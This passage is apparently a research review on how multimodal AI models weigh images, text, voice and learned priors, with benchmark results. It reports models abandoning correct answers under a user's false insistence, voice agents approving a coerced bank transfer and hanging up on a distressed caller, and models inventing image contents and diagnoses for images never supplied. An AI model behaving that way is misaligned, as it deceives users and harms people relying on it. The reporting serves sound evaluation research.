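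All the fitted weights were below one, which could mean that each cue moves a model less when the other is present. But random error in the single-cue measurements also pulls fitted weights towards zero. When Barua and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, the weights rose, and Gemma3's text weight on photographs went from 0.70 to 1.06. The ratio between the two weights barely changed in Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, so their preference for vision is better established than the size of either weight.

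When the researchers let the prior's weight vary, it stayed close to one in three of the models, as Bayes' rule requires. In Qwen3.5 it dropped to between 0.53 and 0.66, so this model's expectations counted for less than they should have once it had evidence.

These log-odds also don't always match the answer a user would see. The researchers had the models reason about a sample of the questions before choosing an answer, and kept only the cases where swapping the answer labels made no difference. The choice agreed with the log-odds 75 to 82 percent of the time, and more often when the log-odds were large.

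### When the model misreads the picture

A model's response to an image alone shows only the evidence the model extracted, which may be less than the image contains. Suppose a sharp photograph of a blue sky would give a careful viewer evidence of +9 for "blue", but a model extracts only +2. A passage about a grey sky supplies −4. With no prior either way and weights of one, the log-odds for "blue" are −2, so the model answers "grey". The equation fits perfectly, so the model appears to have combined its evidence correctly, although it missed most of what the photograph showed.

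Such misreadings could be fairly common in the data. The models in Barua and colleagues' test preferred the image's answer on 69 to 91 percent of the questions when given a clean image and no passage, depending on the model and the type of picture. They preferred the text's answer on 92 to 96 percent when given only the passage. In the image-only cases where a model didn't prefer the image's answer, it may have misread the picture or relied on its prior, or the benchmark's answer may have been doubtful.

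Barua and colleagues' finding that text carries 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images has two possible explanations. The passages usually name the answer, which makes them strong evidence for any reader, and the models may also draw too little from the images. Barua and colleagues recognise that the ratio depends on both. Their results are good evidence against the idea that these models follow text blindly, but they don't show that a model was right to follow the text on any given question. Showing that would require a separate measure of the evidence, such as people's answers to the same blurred images.

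### Blending the cues or copying one of them

Xie and Alanwar used a task with numerical answers, so a model could compromise between the image and the text. They showed six open models a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, along with a sentence that gave the marker's position. They made the marker blurrier and noisier in six steps, and the sentence less precise in six steps, from an exact number to a range half the length of the line. On conflict trials, the positions in the image and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

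For each of the 36 combinations, the study measured a model's actual weight on the image by how far its answers moved with the image. It compared this with the weight an ideal observer would use, given the model's own errors on each cue alone. If a model adjusted its weights exactly as the ideal observer does, the slope of actual weight against ideal weight would be 1. The measured slopes ran from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, so all six models adjusted in the right direction but by too little.

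These slopes depend on how the ideal observer interprets the sentence, and so does any judgement that a model weighs the text correctly. Taken literally, "between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out positions outside the range and favours none inside it, so an observer who sees the marker well inside the range should trust the image. The slopes above use this reading. If the range instead stands for a bell curve centred on 0.5, the slopes rise to between 0.23 and 0.99, and two of the models look almost ideal.

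Between 39 and 78 percent of the answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the stated range rather than a compromise between the text and the image. An average weight doesn't show this. Suppose the image puts the marker at 0.60 and the text puts it at 0.70. A model that blends the two with a weight of 0.3 on the image answers 0.67 every time. Another model copies the text on 70 percent of trials and reads the image on the rest, so it answers either 0.70 or 0.60, and its average is also 0.67. The two models have the same measured weight, but only the first gains precision. If the cues are independent and equally reliable, blending reduces the variance of the errors to 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 of its single-cue value, while switching doesn't reduce it.

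This seems to conflict with the poor performance of the single-cue rule in Barua and colleagues' comparison. The two results may be compatible, because Barua and colleagues recorded probabilities and Xie and Alanwar recorded final answers. A model's probabilities could add up the evidence from both cues, and the model could still output one cue's number if it always picks the most probable token and gives the numbers in between little probability. This would do no harm with colours or names, since no answer lies between "grey" and "blue", but with a fuel level or a dosage the model would lose the benefit of having two sources.

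At the extremes, the models also gave the image too little or too much weight. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler's markings, which made positions harder to read, five models gave the image an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20, so they nearly ignored an image that was still of some use. But when the image was clean and the text gave an exact number, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, although the image could add almost nothing to the number. Xie and Alanwar also tested other forms of conflict, involving expectations about colour in photographs and instructions given to robots.

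### False claims from an insistent user

In these experiments the text was a plain statement with no particular speaker. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, studied text that reads like a user trying to change the model's answer. They selected 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs that all eleven of their models answered correctly, so any model that later gave a wrong answer had first given the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eleven, wrote messages in favour of a wrong option. Some simply insisted on it, and others cited invented details in the picture, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion.

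After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100 to about 52 percent. Accuracy was 85 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 percent for GPT-4o and 16 percent for GPT-4o mini. Larger models usually stayed more accurate than smaller ones from the same family.

GPT-4o kept 80 to 87 percent of its correct answers against arguments, claimed expertise and emotional appeals, but only 26 percent against bare insistence. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a milder version of the same pattern. An ideal observer who trusted the speaker would usually give an argument at least as much weight as insistence, because an argument reports a detail, such as a bird's wings being folded, while insistence shows only that someone disagrees. The researchers suggest that these models yield to insistence because their developers trained them heavily to follow instructions. The models may also resist arguments better because they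 can check an invented detail against the picture. Several of the smaller open models were most vulnerable to arguments, so deference to the user cannot explain all of the errors.

A reminder to check the image raised the four proprietary models' average accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and required short answers in a fixed format, which may have made the models easier to sway than in ordinary use.

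### Words against tone of voice

The words in a spoken sentence can contradict the voice that says them. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) built VoxParadox to test such conflicts for *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* Xie and Alanwar describe it as a set of 2,000 synthetic clips in which, for example, a speaker who sounds like a young adult claims to be elderly. Twelve models chose the answer that matched the voice on 6 to 31 percent of the clips, and the answer that matched the transcript 64 percent of the time.

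Part of the cause is a loss of information. Many audio models use an encoder trained for speech recognition, where pitch and speaker identity are mostly unhelpful, and the encoder's deeper layers suppress them. But probes could still recover some of this information inside the language model when its answer followed the words, so the model also fails to use some of the information it has.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, found a similar gap in four commercial speech-to-speech systems. Each system played an emergency dispatcher calling back a person who said nothing was wrong while crying, a bank officer confirming an $8,400 transfer with a frightened customer, and a recruiter hearing a sarcastic offer to volunteer. In five runs of each scenario per system, all four systems ended the call with the crying person and enrolled the sarcastic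 volunteer every time. They approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs.

Three of the systems could detect the emotion when asked directly. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, for example, reported it in all 20 trials of each emotional clip and in none of the trials of the calm or sincere version. A language model given only the written words detected no distress or fear and reported sarcasm in 5 of 20 trials, so the systems must have used the voice. The fourth system often failed to tell the clips apart, and its decisions were as bad as the others'.

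The systems also confused what was said with how it sounded. When voices with various accents read passages about Italy, Japan or the Netherlands, three of the four systems usually identified the speaker's accent as that of the country in the passage. A passage about Italy is weak evidence that the reader is Italian, so these systems gave the words far too much weight.

The emergency calls and bank transfers are harder to interpret because the best choice also depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. A system could detect that a caller is probably distressed and still end the call, because it treats an unnecessary dispatch as a serious mistake or treats the caller's words as decisive. That would be a fault in how it decides, and changing the weight it gives the voice might not correct it.

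The effect of instructions fits this possibility. Bartelds and colleagues told the systems to attend to the voice and not to act on the words alone when the delivery suggested distress, coercion or insincerity. The systems then referred the frightened customer's transfer to other staff in 15 of 20 runs, and most still approved the calm customer's. But they closed the emergency call in 19 of 20 runs, even though they now mentioned the caller's distress more often. The exact rates are uncertain because the voices were synthetic and each system had only five runs. The contrast is still too large to explain by a failure to detect distress, since systems that mentioned the crying still ended the call.

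## How models weigh an image against what they remember

If a model receives a picture of a three-legged chicken with no caption and is asked how many legs the chicken has, only what it learned in training favours the answer "two". Researchers study this conflict between image and memory by showing models counterfactual images and counting how often the models still give the usual answer.

### Altered animals, logos and boards

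In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a test called VLMBias. They edited images to give 91 animals an extra leg and to change the logos of car and shoe brands, the stars and stripes of national flags, the pieces on chessboards and the number of rows on game boards. They then asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. The test also includes optical illusions changed so that the familiar answer is wrong, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours.

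Five commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered an average of 17 percent of the questions correctly, and 2 percent of those about animals. They gave the expected answer 76 percent of the time, which accounts for about nine in ten of their errors.

All five models scored 100 percent on unaltered pictures. This shows that they had learned about the subjects, but not that they could count the legs or stripes in a picture, because a model that recalled the number instead of counting would also score 100 percent.

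In a second experiment, Vo and colleagues removed the background that helps a model recognise the subject. Accuracy rose from 17 to 38 percent and the share of expected answers fell from 76 to 35 percent, but other wrong answers rose from 7 to 27 percent. When the prior had less influence, the models gained almost as many miscounts as correct answers. Some of the pictures are also hard for people, who scored between about 45 and 96 percent under a time limit.

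### Scenes with reversed roles

Many vision-language models count poorly, so a test that doesn't require counting is a useful check. In *Seeing vs. Believing*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one called CAIT from 400 generated pictures, such as one of a rabbit chasing a tiger. The model chooses between two sentences, one with the usual roles and one with the roles in the picture.

Five people averaged 95 percent, taking under four seconds per picture. The best commercial models came close. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 89 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86 percent and GPT-5.4 scored about 80 percent. Eight open models that answered without reasoning first scored 33 to 48 percent. Guessing between two sentences would give about 50 percent, so most of these models did worse than chance, although Ling and colleagues describe their results as chance level. The low scores suggest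 a systematic pull towards the usual sentence. Some models may also have favoured one answer letter, since several have an F1 score, which penalises lopsided choices, well below their accuracy.

The researchers also had each model describe the picture, then gave the description and the two sentences to three commercial models that did not see the picture. These judges chose correctly 76 percent of the time when they used Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions, although Qwen3-VL-8B itself had been right only 38 percent of the time. It must therefore have described the roles correctly in many pictures for which it chose the wrong sentence. The judges were right only 54 percent of the time with Gemma-3-4B's descriptions, so Gemma-3-4B often described the roles wrongly or unclearly.

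### How newer models score

Scores on VLMBias have risen a lot since 2025. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 77 percent for Seed2.0 Pro, the best result it lists. *SABRE* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on several collections of counterfactual images. The table compares that model's scores, in percent, with the best earlier ones that Vo and colleagues list.

| Collection | Task | Best earlier score | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
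|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | mostly counting | 20 (o4-mini) | 60 |
| ViLP | naming what is pictured | 70 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 70 |
| PhD-CCS | yes or no | 81 (GPT-4o) | 82 |
| VLind-Bench | yes or no | 89 (GPT-4o) | 90 |

The last three rows have hardly changed. The remaining overrides may be hard to eliminate, but some of the questions may also be faulty. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that models could answer over 15 percent of the items in existing collections correctly without any image. Some questions hinted that something was odd. Others were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the colour of a watermelon without specifying the flesh or the rind. Sometimes the "unusual" answer was already the model's default.

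ViSiP-Bench, a collection by Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, has 4,500 pictures of things that are rare but possible. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question asks what he wrote. The researchers first put each question to each model without the picture, and scored the model only where this blind answer was wrong. When shown the picture, GPT-5.5 kept its blind answer in 26 percent of those cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30 percent. The 21 open models ranged from 30 to 72 percent.

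In the paper's overall figures, larger models mostly resist their priors better than smaller ones, although the paper concludes that they do not. That conclusion may be true for some types of question. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate fell from 52 percent at 2 billion parameters to 30 percent at 38 billion, and in Qwen2.5-VL it fell from 63 to 37 percent between the smallest and largest versions.

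Step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects on the two tests. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the reversed roles from 38 to 64 percent, but on ViSiP-Bench it increased how often the same model kept its blind answer, from 43 to 48 percent of cases. The kind of question may explain the difference. Reasoning about who is chasing whom leads a model to check the picture again, while reasoning about a sum produces the correct total instead of the one the boy wrote.

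Many smaller open models remain far behind. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that three of them scored 35 to 37 percent on counterintuitive pictures and roughly 80 percent on ordinary ones. People scored 96 percent on the counterintuitive pictures.

### Prior strength and image clarity

None of these scores explains why the image wins one conflict and loses another. Vankadaru and DuTell tested two possible causes, the strength of the prior and the clarity of the image, in eleven open models and three commercial ones. They assembled 2,320 conflicts, each pairing a picture with an unfinished statement:

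- 500 from WHOOPS, a collection of deliberately odd scenes that includes the pirate with an eagle
- 600 from ViLP
- 493 about colour and 727 about size from Visual CounterFact, the collection that Golovanevsky and colleagues introduced

Their main results come from WHOOPS, where the image won 64 to 82 percent of the conflicts when the pictures were undamaged. Because the image usually wins, an attempt to correct prior override can spoil more right answers than it rescues. If the image wins 75 of 100 conflicts, a change that reverses a fifth of the losses and a tenth of the wins gains 5 right answers but loses 7 or 8. Vankadaru and DuTell saw a similar effect when they cropped pictures to the object that contradicted the prior. Cropping reversed some losses but more wins, and the image's overall win rate fell on eight of the nine models they tested.

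To measure the prior's strength, they took the margin by which a model preferred the expected answer when it received the statement without the picture. For clarity, they blurred the picture or added noise in steps. If σ is the width of the blur in pixels, clarity is 1/(1 + σ²), so an untouched picture has a clarity of 1 and a blur of 3 pixels lowers it to 0.1. Noise has a similar formula. They then fitted this equation for each model:

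log-odds that the image wins = a × ln(clarity) − b × (prior strength) + c

Prior strength is measured relative to its average, and c sets the model's starting level. The weight a ranged from 0.11 to 0.33, and the weight b from 0.09 to 0.24.

For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. Suppose the image wins 73 percent of the time (a log-odds of about 1.0) when the picture is clean and the prior has average strength. A blur of 3 pixels subtracts 0.31 × 2.3 = 0.71 and lowers the win rate to about 57 percent. A prior that is 3 logits stronger than average subtracts 0.66 and lowers it to about 59 percent. Together, they lower it to about 41 percent.

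Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In the other, Gemma-3-12B, the effect of the prior was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two effects seem to add up without changing each other. In tests with blur applied at a fixed image size, the heaviest blur lowered the win rate by 20 to 48 percentage points whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. Letting the effect of blur depend on the prior did not improve predictions for new conflicts.

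The values of b are much smaller than one, the weight an ideal observer would give the prior. This doesn't show that these models underweight their priors, because the equation compares different pictures, and unmeasured variation between them pulls the fitted weights towards zero. When Vankadaru and DuTell changed the prior for a single picture by adding words before the statement, the prior's weight was larger. They did not test whether the weighting was optimal.

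Prior strength and clarity together explain only 3 to 10 percent of the deviance in conflicts that the researchers held out from the fit. Deviance measures how poorly predicted probabilities match yes-or-no outcomes, so this figure is comparable to an R² of 0.03 to 0.10. Given one conflict in which the model followed the image and one in which it did not, the equation ranks them correctly 60 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a deployed system could flag questions on which the model is likely to override the image, but a system using only these two measurements would miss many overrides and raise many false alarms.

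The low figure is weak evidence against the idea that models combine prior and evidence, because the clarity measure covers only the damage the researchers added. Two untouched pictures both count as perfectly clear, even if the eagle fills half of one and is a speck in the other. Yet halving the object's size lowered the margin in favour of the image by 0.60 to 1.08 logits in the four models tested. Blurring only the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits across the eleven models, while greying out an equally large area elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13.

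Damaging the image made all three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, less likely to follow it. They gave the image's answer 83 to 91 percent of the time when shown only a crop around the contradicting object, and 30 to 51 percent of the time when shown a random crop of the same size. The effect of the prior is less certain for these models because the researchers had to use priors measured from the open models instead.

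### Why the size of the image matters when adding blur

Software often shrinks a picture before it reaches the model, which can remove most of the blur an experimenter added. If a photograph is 2,016 pixels wide and the model accepts images 336 pixels wide, a blur of 3 pixels on the original becomes half a pixel after shrinking. The experimenter records a clarity of 0.1, but the same formula gives 0.8 for the picture the model receives.

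Vankadaru and DuTell compared damaging an image before and after shrinking it, using three models that take small images of a fixed size. When they blurred the full-size image or added noise to it, the clarity weights were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01, as if the clarity of the image made no difference. When they damaged the image after shrinking it, the weights rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33, and the prior weights did not change. An experimenter who damages the image before shrinking it could wrongly conclude that a model gives a blurred image as much weight as a sharp one.

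### Naming the object

Xie and Alanwar varied how strongly the question cued the prior while keeping the image the same. They recoloured objects in photographs, such as purple bananas and green stop signs, drew a box around each and asked six open models for its colour. One version of the question named the object ("the banana inside the box") and the other did not ("the object inside the box").

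On clear pictures, naming the object lowered the probability of reporting the pictured colour by 4 to 9 percentage points, a statistically reliable effect in five of the six models. For objects with no usual colour, naming them made no difference or raised the probability by up to 9 points, so the drop comes from the link between the object and its colour rather than from the longer description. Vo and colleagues found a similar effect when they wrote the subject's name on the picture, for example "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

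Poor perception can't easily explain this result, because both versions used the same picture. But the effect of the name is much smaller than the total error rate. The models failed to report the pictured colour on 21 to 36 percent of the clear images. A model can recognise a banana without being told what it is, so its prior may be active even when the question mentions only an "object". The experiment measures how much the name adds to the prior's effect, but not the size of the whole effect.

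Xie and Alanwar also removed colour from the photographs in steps. In five of the models, the name had more influence as the colour faded. Compared with results without the name, it reduced correct reports by 6 to 12 percent on clear images and by 10 to 36 percent at the fourth step. An ideal observer would also rely more on the name as the colour faded. The researchers could not test whether the size of the change was right, because the Bayesian prediction they built from each model's own prior and evidence failed a calibration check.

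### Separating a strong prior from poor sight

A model that wrongly gives the usual answer may have failed to detect what the image shows. Vo and colleagues found that a probe could read the altered leg counts from the visual encoders of vision-language models with 95 percent accuracy, but the models may not have been able to use that information.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) looks for correct answers that a model gives only some of the time. Three models answered each question eight times, with some randomness. The questions came from *CDH-Bench* (2026), a set of counterfactual pictures with ordinary controls. The chance that at least one answer was right was 15 to 22 percentage points higher than the chance that a single answer was. The paper takes this as a sign that the visual evidence was available but suppressed. But repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely,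 and CDH-Bench uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain could have come from models that were unsure and guessing.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, checked more directly what a model had seen. In their main example, a picture shows women playing soccer on a beach and men playing volleyball. The model has to complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach" and answer simple questions about the picture, such as whether anyone is playing soccer, whether the women are, and whether the women are playing volleyball. If it answers all the questions correctly but still completes the sentence with "volleyball", the error is unlikely to come from misreading the image.

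Such cases occur, but they are uncommon. After answering all the simple questions correctly, five open models also completed the sentence correctly 93 to 98 percent of the time when the prior was weaker, and 90 to 96 percent when it was very strong. The difference was 2 to 8 points, depending on the model, and some groups contained only about 50 cases. In 100 selected pairs of sentences for each model, the researchers weakened the prior by rewording the sentence, for instance changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". The rewording could change the completion while the answers to the simple questions stayed the same. The researchers chose the pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs don't indicate how common such cases are.

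In most of the overrides that Fang and colleagues studied, the model also got a simple question wrong, usually by failing to reject the false alternative. Four of the models, in cases where they stuck to a wrong expectation, correctly denied statements like "the women are playing volleyball" only 16 to 30 percent of the time. They usually still recognized that soccer was present and that the women were playing it. Their answers were therefore inconsistent, and it is hard to tell whether they had misread the scene or the prior had also affected their answers to the simple questions.

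Worked examples provide stronger evidence. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, and the direction and position of objects. Before each question, they showed the model up to 32 pictures with correct answers, mixing ordinary and altered pictures where possible. They balanced the answers so that a model could not improve just by learning which answer was common.

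With sixteen examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture. The examples changed neither the picture being asked about nor the model's parameters, so the model must have been able to extract the relevant information from many of the pictures it had got wrong.

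The original answers may have been rational despite the recovery. A set of examples full of altered animals indicates that such animals are common in this test, so an ideal observer would weaken its prior. The examples may also have clarified that "how many legs" refers to the legs in the picture, not the number the species normally has. Either way, the errors in these cases came from how the model used its expectation, not from how it perceived the image.

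Vo and colleagues had tried giving examples of altered animals to the commercial models they tested and found no benefit. Some models that reason before answering questioned whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and examples, and neither shows which difference explains their differing results. The smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained less from examples than the larger ones, so the benefit depends partly on the model.

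Examples help less when the model lacks the underlying skill. With examples, the two larger versions of Qwen3-VL gained about 30 points at counting legs on altered animals but lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary ones, which would be expected if they had switched from reliable memory to less reliable counting. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior favours a particular number. Examples did not consistently improve accuracy on these pictures and reduced it for some counts.

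## What happens when the image is taken away

A modality ablation tests whether a model needs an image by removing it, asking the same questions again and comparing the scores. The score with the image is the model's sighted accuracy. The score without it is the blind accuracy, which over a whole benchmark measures how many questions the model can answer correctly without the image. Vankadaru and DuTell used blind answers to measure a model's prior on single questions.

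### Ways to remove an image

An experimenter can delete the image, damage it or put another in its place. These changes test different things.

| Change | What the model still receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The question and any answer options | Whether the text alone gives the answer away |
| A plain grey or black picture | The text and an empty picture | The same, but with an input of the usual form |
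| Blur, noise or partial blackout | The general scene | Whether the answer depends on fine detail |
| Only the relevant object hidden | The surroundings, and often the object's outline | Whether the context suggests the answer |
| An unrelated picture | A clear picture that has no bearing on the question | Whether the model notices the mismatch |
| An edited picture with a different right answer | A complete picture that supports a new answer | Whether the answer follows the image |

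*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to the same questions with the image intact, partly hidden and removed. One of its benchmarks, POPE, tests whether models can tell if a photograph contains a particular object, so guessing gives about 50 percent. Seven open models scored 94 to 98 percent with intact photographs, 76 to 81 percent with three quarters of each photograph blacked out, and 50 to 57 percent with no photograph. The models therefore needed an image to do well on POPE, but they could often answer correctly with most of it hidden.

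A test can also remove the question instead of the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish-language evaluation, includes a test that gives the model only the picture and the answer options, because models can sometimes identify the right option from how the options are worded.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Raw blind scores are hard to compare because guessing earns 50 percent on a two-option test and almost nothing when the model has to write its own answer. Chance-corrected retention removes this difference:

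retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (sighted accuracy − chance)

A value of 0 means that the model does no better than chance without the image, and a value of 1 means that the image adds nothing.

On POPE, for example, Gemma-3-12B scored 94 percent with the photographs and 57 percent without them. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the model kept only (57 − 50) / (94 − 50) = 16 percent of its advantage over guessing. Without this correction, dividing 57 by 94 would give 61 percent.

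Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 20 models on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two options. The models scored 57 to 94 percent with the images and 49 to 60 percent without them, so most of them also lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing on these questions.

### Balanced pairs and shifted answers

Blind tests are older than today's models. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, trace the concern behind them to Goyal and colleagues (2017), who found that models trained on VQA, a large set of questions about photographs, could often answer from the question alone. For example, if the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes", a model can score well on them by learning that pattern.

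Goyal and colleagues responded with VQA v2, a balanced version of the dataset that pairs a question with two similar pictures whose answers differ. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer to both, so it gets at most one right.

Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed the distribution of answers instead. In their version, VQA-CP, the common answers to a type of question differ between the training and test sets. For example, the usual answer to questions about sports might be "tennis" in training but "skiing" in the test. A model that relies on the pattern it learned will then do badly, whereas VQA v2 only makes such a pattern less useful.

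This second method works only if the prior comes from the benchmark's own training set. Current models learn priors from enormous collections of text and images, which a benchmark's designers cannot rearrange.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested how recent commercial models respond when a question refers to a missing image. They wrote 200 open-ended questions, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, covering 20 categories. They sent the questions without images and without mentioning that the images were missing. They used GPT-5 to judge the answers, counting an answer as a mirage if it neither noted the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

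The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. Adding a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most of them. The companies' chat interfaces produced mirages less often than their APIs, unless the user also wrote that the message had an attachment.

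The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify a celestial object, GPT-4.1 described Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. Since their answers differed, the models were evidently making up a plausible picture rather than recalling a particular one.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, 200 times for each kind. The model diagnosed disease more often than it reported a normal result, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its common diagnoses. The prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment, so the model had more reason than usual to assume an image existed. Expecting disease may also be reasonable, since people who ask for a diagnosis are more likely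 than average to be ill. But the model was clearly wrong to report findings from an image it had never received.

### Blind scores on standard benchmarks

The same researchers ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. On average, the models' accuracy without them was 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy with them. This ratio does not account for correct guesses. The table corrects the researchers' counts for chance for two of the models on three benchmarks. Chance accuracy is 25 percent for MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and about 20 percent for the other two. All figures in the table are percentages.

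| Model and benchmark | Blind | Sighted | Blind divided by sighted | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 76 | 63 | 45 |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 44 | 66 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44 | 62 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 45 | 81 | 55 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 38 | 78 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32 | 69 | 47 | 25 |

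The corrected figures are lower but still substantial, especially for MMMU-Pro, whose designers had tried to remove questions that a model could answer from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues state that blind accuracy was larger than the gain from the image in every case they tested. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, where the image added about 40 and 37 points.

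A small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a test set that the benchmark's creators had kept private, it outscored every commercial model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 percent. Its advantage was that it had studied so many questions written in the same way. Even so, if a model can reach a high score on this benchmark from patterns in the questions, that score can't be evidence of skill at reading X-rays.

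### Telling a model to guess

Asadi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with an added sentence saying the image was gone and asking for its best guess and a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with the added sentence in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. The researchers suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess.

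That explanation is uncertain, because the experiment tested only GPT-5.1 and the added sentence changed several things at once. It may have made the model more cautious, or the request for a reason may have changed how the model chose. Either way, benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing, and this check can miss questions that the model would answer correctly if the prompt didn't mention the missing image.

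### Removing the questions that models can guess

To make existing benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23 to 26 percent of the questions on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, where Gemini 2.5 Pro moved narrowly ahead of GPT-5.1.

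Much of this deletion would happen even if no question's text gave away its answer, because models sometimes guess correctly. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 1 − 0.75³ = 58 percent of the time. With five options, the figure is 49 percent.

The method also biases the remaining set, because it keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that can't read the picture and falls back on the guess it made without it will always be wrong. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 percent on the full set to 15.4 percent on the remaining questions, which is below chance. The low score probably reflects this selection as well as weak vision. Asadi and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

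### Benchmarks that need the image

On other tests, removing the image lowers scores sharply. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about what a scene in an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 percent with the images and videos and 6.6 percent without them. People scored 93.1 percent.

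Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra passed 67 questions at least once in three attempts, but only four on all three. Many of these passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind a boat. Another question mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel. The model correctly inferred a flood, but invented uprooted trees as evidence.

The blind score on this test is much lower than those in *Mirage* partly because the model had to write its own answers, so it could not gain from eliminating options. Its instructions also told it not to guess and to say so if it lacked information, while Asadi and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts required an answer. The 6.6 percent figure therefore partly measures how readily the model declines to guess, and some of the other questions may be easier to guess than the figure suggests.

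Singla and colleagues found a similar drop in six open models, using 540 images from 21 benchmarks. On the original questions, the models scored 40 to 69 percent with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it, with each model losing 34 to 61 points. Random choice among four options would give 25 percent, so the models must mostly have been writing their own answers or declining to answer. The researchers did not test commercial models without the images because of the cost.

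They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about the same images. It wrote the hardest set from the image alone. This set exposes a weakness in the retention formula. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 49.8 percent with the image and 5.2 percent without it on the original questions, and 10.0 and 3.0 percent on the hardest set. If chance is close to zero, its retention rises from 10 to 30 percent even though its blind score fell, because its score with the image fell by a larger proportion. The ratio is not very informative when accuracy with the image is close to chance, so the two scores are worth reporting alongside it.

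How much the image helps varies widely across benchmarks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that images raised the accuracy of a group of five models by 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM, which asks medical questions. The medical gain may be small because these models couldn't interpret the images, rather than because the questions hardly need them. GPT-5.1 gained about 22 points from images on the same benchmark in the tests by Asadi and colleagues.

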